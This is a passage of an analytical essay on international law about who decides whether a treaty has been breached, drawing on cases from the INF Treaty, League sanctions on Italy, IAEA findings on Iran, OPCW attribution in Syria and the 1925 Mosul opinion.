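There is also some doubt about whom the procedure binds. Voulgaris quotes a WTO panel which concluded in 2000 that Article 65 did not seem to have become customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. If the panel was right, states outside the Vienna Convention, including the United States, don't have to follow these steps. Even a party to the Convention that has given no notice may cite its accuser's breach as a defence, which makes counter-accusations easy.

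The result can be different when a treaty has its own tribunal. Croatia and Slovenia agreed in 2009 to send their border dispute to arbitration. In 2015 newspapers published recordings of the arbitrator appointed by Slovenia privately discussing the case with a Slovenian official, and Croatia declared the agreement at an end. But the tribunal had power to settle disputes about the agreement's interpretation and application. After replacing the members who had resigned, it ruled on whether Croatia could leave. In the award that Voulgaris excerpts, it found that Slovenia had broken the agreement but that Croatia was not entitled to end it. Although the definition of a material breach does not mention how serious the breach must be, the tribunal held that a party could end the treaty only if the breach defeated the treaty's object and purpose. The arbitration could continue because of the steps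 taken to repair the damage.

Under the default rules, Croatia could have acted on its own view, at its own risk. The tribunal's ruling kept the agreement in force, but Croatia stayed out of the remaining proceedings and rejected the final award in 2017. Croatia also had an obvious complaint that the tribunal was ruling on the damage to its own integrity.

### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the US State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range the treaty prohibited. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge, and in January 2019 it displayed what it described as the missile's container and launcher and said the missile's maximum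 range was 480 kilometres.

Russia made three accusations of its own. It claimed that the launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors, that the rockets the Americans used as targets in missile-defence tests had a range the treaty banned, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected all three claims, so each government had now accused the other of a breach and judged itself compliant.

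The treaty provided for a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, in which either side could raise questions about compliance. After meeting in 2003, it did not meet again until November 2016, more than two years after the public accusation. Neither that meeting nor another in December 2017 settled anything. Earlier meetings might have helped the two sides exchange technical data, especially as their rights to inspect each other's sites had expired in 2001. But the commission consisted only of the two governments' representatives and could decide nothing unless both agreed, so it could not have ruled against either of them.

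In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations, citing Russia's material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty too. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

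The allies' endorsement is some evidence that the United States was right, because several European governments wanted to keep the treaty and had little reason to invent an excuse for ending it. But the allies relied heavily on intelligence that outsiders could not check, and no body independent of the two sides ever determined how far the missile could fly.

### Self-judging clauses

Either party could leave the INF Treaty if "it decides" that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. This clause is self-judging, meaning that each party decides for itself whether the condition is met. The withdrawing state had to describe the events in its notice, but it did not have to convince anyone that they had happened, so the American withdrawal did not legally depend on the missile's range. The suspension in February, however, rested on an actual breach by Russia and would have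 been unlawful without one.

A few words can determine whether a clause is self-judging. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s over American support for rebels, one of the treaties in dispute allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The International Court of Justice compared this with the main world trade agreement, which has an exception for action that a state "considers necessary". Because the treaty before it lacked the word "considers", the Court held that it could judge necessity.

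Even the phrase "it considers" may not fully exclude a judge. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel gave Russia wide freedom to decide what its security required, but checked for itself whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations, which was also a condition of the security exception. The United States had argued that the exception was entirely self-judging. Drafters would therefore be wise to attach "it considers" to every condition in the clause if they want to keep judges out, and to omit the phrase if they want a judge to decide.

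The one serious argument for a self-judging exit is that a government may refuse to give up a weapon if it can't leave the treaty when it thinks its survival is at stake. A treaty with an easy exit may be better than none. The six-month notice period softens the effect of an exit by giving the other parties time to negotiate or prepare. But a party that can leave whenever it chooses may have little patience for proving a breach.

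### The League of Nations

Under Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, a member that went to war in disregard of its promises to settle disputes peacefully counted as having committed an act of war against all the other members. They were supposed to cut off trade with it at once. But the article did not name anyone to decide whether a member had broken its promises.

In October 1921, the League of Nations Assembly resolved that each member had a duty to decide for itself whether a breach had been committed. The League's Council could give its opinion, circulate its reasons and invite members to act, but it could not bind them. In effect, the Assembly kept the default rule but added a public signal that members could use to coordinate.

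The arrangement had its main test after Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later, fourteen governments represented on the Council, including Ethiopia's, agreed that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant, and only Italy dissented. The question then went to the Assembly. Each member was supposed to decide individually, so the president did not hold an ordinary vote and treated silence as agreement with the Council. Fifty of the 54 members present agreed, Italy objected, and Austria, Hungary and Albania declined to agree.

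So a system in which each member judged for itself produced a nearly unanimous finding in little more than a week. The response was much weaker. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, refused it loans and banned imports of Italian goods, but they did not cut off its oil. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League ended its sanctions in July. These measures failed even though members largely agreed that a breach had occurred. The governments were unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to stop it, partly because Britain and France hoped to keep Italy as an ally against Germany.

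This case does not show that individual judgement works well in general, because a large army had openly crossed a border and no member needed secret intelligence to know what had happened. The Assembly would have found it harder to judge F's nets.

### The Security Council

The UN Charter gives this decision to a central body, the Security Council. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" and decides how to respond. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, so its judgement can replace nearly two hundred separate ones.

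The Security Council can also act quickly. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, it found a breach of the peace and demanded that Iraq withdraw. But acting quickly depends on agreement among the five permanent members, each of which can veto a finding. A permanent member can block a finding against itself, because the Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain does not apply to these decisions.

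Article 39 was also written to deal with questions of peace, not to decide whether a party has broken an agreement. The Council may act against a state that has broken no agreement, because a "threat to the peace" need not be illegal. It may also ignore a clear treaty violation that it thinks threatens nobody. Even when the Council finds a breach, its members may disagree about what the finding allows each of them to do, as they did over Iraq in 2002 and 2003.

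Milan Bartoš raised a more basic objection to letting political bodies judge breaches in the International Law Commission's 1963 debate. Waldock had proposed that when a state broke the founding treaty of an international organisation, the organisation's own organ should decide, under its normal voting rules, whether to suspend or end any member's rights. Bartoš replied that the Commission would be moving from law into politics if it let a non-judicial body determine violations. Tunkin was content to let each organisation settle the problem itself. Bartoš was right that a council's members may vote for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The objection is weaker if another body has already determined the breach and the council decides only how to respond.

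### Collective defence

Alliances face a related problem. Someone has to decide that one member has been attacked before the others can come to its aid, and a powerful ally might claim that an attack has occurred because it wants a reason to fight.

The International Court of Justice addressed this question in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States argued that it was helping to defend El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua had supplied with arms. The Court held that the victim must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help, and that an ally cannot rely on its own assessment alone. El Salvador made its declaration to the Court in August 1984, long after the United States began the activities that Nicaragua complained of. The Court rejected the American defence by twelve votes to three.

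Under this rule, the victim must declare that it has been attacked, but its declaration isn't enough. The Court also examined whether an armed attack had taken place, and held that supplying weapons to rebels did not amount to one. The rule therefore lets the victim refuse rescue, but leaves the final decision about whether an attack occurred to a court, if one has jurisdiction. This protects small states from allies they did not invite. But a victim may be too frightened of its attacker to speak, or may no longer have a government able to do so.

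NATO used a different sequence in 2001. On 12 September its members agreed that the previous day's attacks on New York and Washington would count as an attack on all of them under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty if the attacks were found to have been directed from abroad. American officials then briefed the allies on the evidence, much of it classified. On 2 October NATO's Secretary General announced that the condition had been met.

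Separating the two steps let the allies show support within a day while they waited almost three weeks for the facts. But the September text did not specify who would make the determination, and the evidence came mainly from the United States, the country that had been attacked. The allies were unlikely to reject that evidence as too weak so soon after nearly three thousand people had died. Still, a mistaken determination would have committed them to less than it might seem, since Article 5 requires each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary".

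### Comparing the four deciders

A treaty can leave the decision to each party or give it to a political council, a technical body or a court. The table roughly compares how these options usually work, though a well-drafted treaty could improve on several of the entries.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Acceptance by powerful states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party | Immediate | Depends on its own intelligence | None | High, because they give up no control |
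| Political council | Days if members agree, perhaps never if they don't | Mostly borrowed from members | Low | High if they have a veto |
| Technical body | Weeks to months | High on measurement, lower on interpretation | Moderate, depending on who appoints and pays it | Moderate, and lower if its findings trigger penalties |
| Court | Usually years | High on law, but needs outside experts on technical facts | High | Low where security is at stake |

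Leaving the decision to each party is most defensible when a delay could be fatal. If F were secretly building a weapon that could destroy A, no government of A would wait 31 months for a conciliation report. If a rule required A to wait, A would probably break it, adding a second violation to F's. The argument is much weaker in a dispute over cod, because A can wait a season for an answer and recover most of its losses later.

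The argument for a political council is that the governments that decide on the breach must also respond to it, and they are more likely to bear the cost of sanctions if they helped reach the verdict. This is unreliable, because governments can vote for a finding and then do very little, as they did with Italy. But a court that ruled against Italy would still have needed the same governments to stop selling it oil.

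A technical body would have been most useful in a dispute about measurement, like the one over Soviet nuclear tests. Specialists have sometimes decided for themselves whether a breach occurred. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, an enforcement branch ruled on compliance, and its ten members served as individuals, not as government delegates. In April 2008 it found that Greece's system for counting its greenhouse gas emissions fell short of the rules, and it suspended Greece from the treaty's emissions trading. Greece fixed the problem and regained its rights that November. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave the treaty. A technical verdict seems to work best when compliance is easy and the state wants to stay in the treaty. Specialists in measurement also have no special authority over C's question of whether accidental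 catch counts towards the limit.

A court is good at answering C's question. It has to hear both sides and give reasons that guide later cases, so the six states would need to argue about accidental catch only once. It is also the only one of the four designed to treat F the same whether F is the weakest fishing state or the strongest. But strong states can often avoid it. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case in January 1985, after the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

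The parties can also split the decision among different bodies. In the fishery, a technical body could determine how many tonnes F landed, and a small standing panel could rule on whether accidental catch counts. The other five governments could then decide together whether to close their ports. F would find it harder to blame its rivals for a finding they had not made, and D could support the finding without accusing its neighbour. Each government could still ignore the finding, but it could no longer cite its own port records as the reason.

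## How the facts are established

A technical body that only had to report how many tonnes F landed would still need access to F's ports. F has the most to lose from an inquiry and also holds most of the evidence, because it controls the ports, keeps the records and employs most of the witnesses.

### Why inspectors report and governments decide

In most arms-control treaties that have inspectors, the inspectors establish the facts and member governments decide whether those facts amount to a breach. One reason is that inspectors have to return, and a state is more likely to admit them if they don't also judge whether it broke the treaty. Governments also find it easier to accept a measurement that doesn't commit them to anything. D might agree that F landed 14,000 tonnes of fish long before it would agree to close its ports.

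The drawback is that governments can leave a damning report unanswered for years, while the accused can truthfully say that no inspector has found it in breach.

The line between establishing facts and judging whether a commitment has been broken also isn't always clear. An inspector who writes that a government's explanation isn't credible has already made a judgement. Drafters can also put the line in the wrong place. Who dropped a chemical bomb is as much a question of fact as what the bomb contained, but the first inspectors to investigate such attacks in Syria were allowed to report only on the chemical.

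### Where the accused party can obstruct

The simplest way to obstruct an inquiry is to keep inspectors out until the evidence is gone. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes what happened at Lavisan-Shian, a Tehran site linked to nuclear weapons research. Iran cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived in June 2004, they found nothing left to sample, and Iran would not let them examine the rubble it had removed. Iran says the city needed the land for a road.

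A state can also object to particular inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced specialists, a step it calls a "sovereign prerogative" under its agreement with the Agency. Under the tighter rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member may reject inspectors when it first receives their names but can't remove anyone from the team once it has notice of an inspection.

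The inspectors' mandate and budget are easier targets for an accused state with powerful friends. A mandate that expires is especially weak because opponents only have to block its renewal. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that eleven members of the Security Council voted on 17 September 2026 to extend the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, which ended the panel. Some treaties give nobody a mandate to inspect. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so Russia had none to turn to when it complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine.

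The IAEA sends its reports on individual countries to member governments and officially releases them to the public only if its Board of Governors agrees. If a report stays confidential, each side can describe it as it likes.

### Two rules for launching an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, anywhere on another member's territory. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors, and to its Executive Council of 41 governments. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, explains that the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Preparations continue while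 the Council deliberates, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it, and they have 96 hours to decide. Nobody has used the rule, because the treaty isn't in force. It can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

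The difference matters most when governments would rather not take sides. If each council split evenly among supporters of an inspection, opponents and abstainers, about 14 members of the chemical council would vote to stop the inspection. They would need 31, so it would go ahead. In the test-ban council, 17 members would vote for the inspection, but they would need 30, so it would not take place. In the fishery, D wants to stay out of the quarrel, but abstaining would help A under the chemical rule and F under the test-ban rule.

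The formula for weighing errors gives some support to the chemical rule. A needless inspection usually does much less harm than a false finding of breach, so an inspection should require less suspicion. If missing a breach is nine times as bad as inspecting an innocent state, and the inspection would reliably find any breach, then inspecting is worthwhile once the probability of a breach passes 10 percent. Few councils would gather 30 votes for an inspection at that level of suspicion.

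The test-ban negotiators had reasons to be more cautious, though. Their inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days with an extension, whereas a chemical challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. The test-ban treaty also has a worldwide network of sensors, and its drafters intended the breadth of the whole system to deter evasion, according to FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification rules. An inspection would therefore usually follow evidence that every member could examine. The figure of 30 was also a political compromise, because China had wanted a two-thirds majority.

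### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it very easy for a member state to launch a challenge inspection of another member. Yet no state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has repeatedly accused other members of breaking it.

The best explanation is probably that an accuser has a lot to lose. The inspected state learns of the request at least 12 hours before the team arrives and then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site, which gives the state about five days in total. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site for much of this time, but a government could still destroy documents or pour chemicals down a drain. It may also cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the team sees.

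A government that makes a correct accusation can still be discredited by an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose, for example, that a government is 80 percent sure that a plant holds a banned weapon, and that inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding the weapon if it is there. The inspectors will then find nothing 60 percent of the time. That result should lower the government's confidence only to 67 percent, but the accused will present it as proof of innocence, and many other governments will believe it. The accuser may also have exposed a spy to learn which plant to name.

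Governments can also take gentler steps under Article IX of the convention (*CWC Treaty Article 09*). A member can ask the Executive Council to help clarify a doubt and, if the doubt remains after 60 days, request a special session of all the member states. A challenge inspection looks extreme by comparison, and increasingly so the longer governments go without requesting one.

The threat of inspection is not always enough to stop states from cheating, and it did not stop Syria. Making such inspections routine might work better. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, each state had to accept a quota of inspections, so a visit did not amount to an accusation. A treaty that covers computing clusters could set a similar quota.

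### Iran and the IAEA

For nuclear material, there are more steps between inspection and verdict. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. The Director General reports any problems to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

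In November 2003 the Director General of the IAEA reported that Iran had hidden a uranium enrichment programme for 18 years. The IAEA Board made no finding of non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and they wanted to keep talking. After Iran resumed part of its nuclear work in 2005, the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance, and cited the 2003 report for the details. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) records the vote on 24 September as 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. The Arms Control Association noted that the Board did not decide then when to refer Iran to the Security Council. It referred Iran the following February, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006.

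The Board had therefore waited 22 months to draw a conclusion from facts it already had. The delay may have been useful, because Iran had a reason to keep enrichment suspended while a finding was still possible. But other states could see that the Board would time a finding to suit a negotiation.

A second investigation began in 2019, when inspectors found traces of processed uranium at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran that Iran had not declared. The Board asked for a full assessment in November 2024, and Rafael Grossi, the Director General, delivered it on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three sites and that the sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Some uranium from old laboratory experiments was missing, and the inspectors could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared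 material or kept it hidden.

Grossi also concluded, in Iran's favour, that there were "no credible indications" of an undeclared structured programme still under way, an assessment highlighted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. But UN News (2025) reported that he told the Board that without Iran's help, the Agency could not give an assurance that its nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

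On 12 June the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to Murphy (2025), in *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*. The text of its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), shows what it added to Grossi's report:

- Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly constituted non-compliance.
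- The Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.
- The case raised questions within the Security Council's competence, though the Board put off reporting it there.

The Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's conduct during the investigation, so it did not have to prove exactly what had happened at the sites two decades earlier. It did not find that Iran had diverted material or was building a bomb. A duty to cooperate is very useful to fact-finders because an accused party that destroys evidence of an old violation commits a new one, often in view of inspectors.

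This resembles American reasoning in the 1980s, when officials called Soviet violations of the nuclear testing limit likely because they could not verify compliance. But Iran had promised to declare its material and help inspectors account for it, whereas the Soviet duty to hand over test data had not yet taken effect. The Board's case would have been much weaker if it had relied only on the Agency's inability to rule out diversion.

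### Iran's objections and the referral of 2026

Iran replied that no IAEA report had mentioned non-compliance or diversion, according to Iran International. But the Agency's Statute requires the Board to act on any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so the Board can make that finding even if the inspectors have not.

Iran had made more detailed objections a week earlier, in a note that the Agency circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran complained that the evidence came from Israel, which it accused of sabotaging its facilities and assassinating its scientists. It would be unwise to convict a state on its enemy's intelligence alone, but inspectors collected the uranium particles themselves, so they did not have to rely on Israel for that evidence. The fishing states could use E's informant in the same way,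 with E telling the inspectors which harbour to visit and the inspectors counting the fish.

Iran also protested that several allegations were new to it, including one about cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin, a site outside Tehran. If so, the objection is a good one, since a fact-finder should normally put an allegation to the accused before reporting it to others. Iran's claim that saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites is less convincing, because Iran was still promising supporting documents years after inspectors found the particles. Albright and colleagues, who favour a hard line on Iran, add that the Agency had evidence Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

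Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for resuming inspections. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the Board passed another critical resolution. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3 to repeat its finding (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), but it still did not report Iran to the Security Council.

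The IAEA board finally referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Iran's ambassador argued that the attacks had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'* quotes a deputy foreign minister as saying that the attackers were using the disruption they had caused as a pretext.

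Iran is right that a state should not be held responsible for failing to give access that someone else's bombs have made impossible. However, the Board made its original finding before the attacks, and Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that Iran was also withholding access to facilities that had not been attacked, other than the Bushehr power plant. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported that Russia and China had voted against putting the subject on that day's agenda. They lost 11 to 2 because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, but they can veto any new sanctions. UN sanctions had already returned in 2025 through the separate snapback process.

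### Naming the culprit in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the weapons it declared. New reports of chlorine attacks soon followed. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether someone had used toxic chemicals, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. It could confirm, for example, that a helicopter had dropped a barrel of chlorine on a village, but could not say whose air force flew the helicopter.

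In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously, with Russia's support, to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. By October 2017 this body had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. The deadliest was the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, which it attributed to the government.

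The mandate was due to expire in November 2017. In less than four weeks, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to renew it. Russia argued that the investigators should have visited Khan Shaykhun and taken samples at the airbase from which the plane allegedly flew. The investigators replied that the town was too dangerous to visit and that they had enough other evidence. Samples the Syrian government itself had supplied also contained sarin. Even if Russia's criticisms had been sound, they would have justified improving the investigation more than ending it.

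Britain and eleven other states then requested a special session of all OPCW members. *Confrontation at the OPCW* (Hart, 2018) notes that the organisation had held only three such sessions in 21 years. On 27 June 2018 the members instructed the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 in favour and 24 against, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast and won 77 percent. It would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes.

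This decision made the new investigators more secure than their predecessors. Their mandate had no expiry date, so an opponent could not end it by blocking a renewal. Opponents could still challenge the funding. That November, Russia and others voted against the OPCW budget that paid for the work, but it passed by 99 votes to 27.

In the Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), Russia accused the sponsors of politicising the OPCW and said that the members had no right to assess the work of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW had neither set up nor controlled. Russia and Syria also argued that the convention gave the staff no power to assign blame. They said that governments would have to amend the convention to create such a power, and that questions of responsibility belonged to the Security Council.

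*The Attribution Decision*, a legal article on the vote, takes seriously the question of how far an international organisation may extend its own powers. Supporters mainly replied that the convention already tells member states to take the measures needed to ensure compliance, which they can hardly do for a ban on using chemical weapons without knowing who used them. The opening paragraphs of the decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), acknowledge the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace. Naming a culprit imposes no sanctions, so the Council kept its powers. The charge of politicisation is stronger, because the members chose Syria as the subject when they already knew whom the earlier investigators had blamed, though they did not vote on who was guilty of any attack.

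### How sure the fact-finder has to be

The new Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020, on three attacks around the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force was responsible. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), this was the first time the Secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

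UN commissions of inquiry often use the same standard. It is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal court needs to convict. The International Criminal Court uses it to issue an arrest warrant, near the start of a case. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, which showed readers more about how confident it was in each finding than a single threshold does.

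Syria and Russia objected that the team had not visited the sites and had relied on witnesses and samples from areas that the government's enemies controlled. These are real weaknesses, but Syria had refused to let the team in. If investigators had to visit every site before reaching a conclusion, any accused government could prevent a finding by refusing them entry. The team also compared its witnesses' accounts with other evidence, including impurities in the sarin that matched the chemistry of Syria's stockpile.

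A low standard is defensible for a report that opens a case, as long as the body that receives it keeps that standard in mind. The OPCW's Executive Council was less careful in July 2020. HSToday reported that it cited the team's "reasonable grounds", then expressed concern that Syria's use of chemical weapons "establishes" that the country had not declared and destroyed its whole arsenal. The Council was probably right. After rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, the new government promised the OPCW that it would destroy whatever remained of his chemical weapons programme. But the Council did not explain what further evidence justified treating a belief on reasonable grounds as an established fact.

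## Whether the accused party may take part

Suppose the inspectors report that F, one of the six fishing states, landed 14,000 tonnes, and the six meet to decide whether F has broken its promise. The other five ought to hear what F knows about its own boats, but they have little reason to trust its vote.

### Five degrees of participation

F could take part in five ways, each of which gives it more influence than the one before:

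- F can be heard, so that it answers the charge before the others decide.
- F can see the evidence, such as A's satellite images, in time to check it.
- F can deliberate, staying in the room while the others discuss what the evidence means.
- F can vote, and its vote counts like anyone else's.
- F can veto the decision, even if the other five agree.

If a decision needs everyone's agreement, a vote is also a veto.

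An old legal maxim holds that no one may be the judge in their own case. Under a companion rule, the judge must hear the other side. The two rules are compatible because the accused party can give the deciders information without voting. If F can show that the inspectors weighed whole fish when the agreement counts gutted fish, the other five can check the claim and change their minds. But F would vote against a finding of breach whether or not it had cheated, so the others would learn nothing from its vote.

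Suppose that one accusation in five is mistaken, and that an accused state with access to the evidence can prove the mistake half the time. Five states that follow the inspectors will make 20 false findings in every 100 accusations. If they hear the accused first, they will make 10. A guilty state has no mistake to prove, but it can delay the finding considerably by claiming there was one.

A hearing helps F much less if F cannot see the evidence, because F can then do little more than deny everything. Iran made this kind of complaint in 2025, when it said that several of the IAEA's allegations were new to it. But disclosing the evidence could expose E's informant. The other states could base their case only on evidence that F may see, but this will sometimes let a guilty state off.

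Whether F should be present during deliberation is harder to decide. If it is, it can correct a misunderstanding at once. But D may not speak frankly about a neighbour who is listening, and F will learn which states are wavering and can offer them something. A reasonable compromise is to let F speak, send it out, and call it back if anyone raises a point it hasn't answered.

### The Mosul opinion

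In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, had to decide how a council that acted only by unanimous vote could rule on a dispute between two states represented on it.

Turkey and Britain, which then governed Iraq, both claimed the province of Mosul. In the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, they agreed to fix the frontier by "friendly arrangement" within nine months. If they failed, the dispute would go to the Council of the League of Nations, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lausanne Peace Treaty Part I Political Clauses*. They reached no agreement, so the dispute went to the Council, where Britain had a permanent seat. Turkey hadn't joined the League but sat with the Council for this case. It maintained that no decision could bind it without its consent. The Council asked the Court what kind of decision it was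 supposed to make, whether the decision had to be unanimous, and whether Turkey and Britain could vote.

The Court's reasoning had five steps:

1. The two countries had wanted a definite frontier, so the Council's decision would bind them both.
2. The decision had to be unanimous. That was the League's general rule, and the Treaty of Lausanne made no exception to it. The Court added that Council decisions drew their authority from unanimous support. It found it "hardly conceivable" that the League would settle questions of world peace against the will of the members who would bear most of the consequences.
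3. If unanimity included Turkey and Britain, however, either could prevent any decision. The treaty had sent the dispute to the Council precisely because the two could not agree.
4. The League's Covenant already dealt with this problem elsewhere. Under Article 15, a Council report on a dispute took full effect if every member other than the disputants agreed to it. Under Article 16, the Council could expel a member by the vote of all the others. The Court saw in these provisions the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit".
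5. Turkey and Britain could therefore take part in the vote, but the Council would ignore their votes when it decided whether the result was unanimous.

Both disputants kept their voice and lost their veto. Every other member of the Council kept its veto.

The Spectator's *Turning from The Hague Court to the League itself* (1925) describes the meeting at which the Council considered the opinion. The Turkish delegate, Munir Bey, objected that the Council's members were diplomats and politicians, who should defend their own countries and not judge others. The Council then adopted the opinion unanimously. The British representative didn't vote, but Munir Bey made a show of voting. If he voted no, as seems likely, the Council disregarded his vote and so was already applying the rule it was voting on.

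A few days later the Council awarded most of the province to Iraq. Turkey had stopped taking part by then, and the Court had said that Turkey's consent wasn't needed. Britain and Iraq still secured Turkey's acceptance of the frontier in June 1926 by giving it a share of Iraq's oil royalties in the *Treaty between the United Kingdom and Iraq and Turkey* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1927).

Valentin Jeutner attacks the Court's opinion in *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019). He points out that the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, had assured Turkey during the negotiations that nobody would decide the matter without its consent. He adds that reports under Article 15 were recommendations, so they were a poor model for a binding decision. The maxim against judging one's own case exists to keep judges impartial,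 but the Council was a political body. Jeutner argues that political bodies could hardly vote at all if they had to ignore the votes of everyone with a stake in the outcome.

His points about Curzon and Article 15 are strong, and even Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer who admired the opinion, called it a "bold piece of judicial legislation". The objection to the maxim seems weaker, because a council that gives a binding ruling on a dispute between two states is doing a judge's work, even if its members are not judges by profession. But if the council was acting as a judge, Munir Bey had a point about the other members, who had interests of their own and whose votes all counted.

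The League didn't apply the rule consistently. After Japan's army moved into Manchuria in 1931, thirteen members of the Council voted to call for its withdrawal by a fixed date. Japan voted against, and the Council treated the resolution as defeated because it was acting under Article 11 of the Covenant, which made no exception for disputants. China then moved the case to Article 15, under which Japan's vote didn't count, and in February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1. Excluding Japan's vote allowed the League to reach a finding, but Japan left the League and kept Manchuria.

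### The duty to abstain in the UN Charter

When the great powers planned the UN Security Council in 1945, Britain and the United States wanted parties to a dispute to abstain from voting even on sanctions and the use of force. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept such a large limit on its veto. They agreed to require abstention only in votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Article 27(3) of the Charter, which also gives the permanent members their veto, requires that in such votes "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting".

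Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, by a research organisation that follows the Council, sets out four conditions that must all hold before the duty applies:

- The decision is not procedural. A vote on the agenda, for example, does not count.
- The decision falls under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, or under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies.
- There is a dispute, and not merely what the Charter calls a "situation".
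- The member is a party to that dispute.

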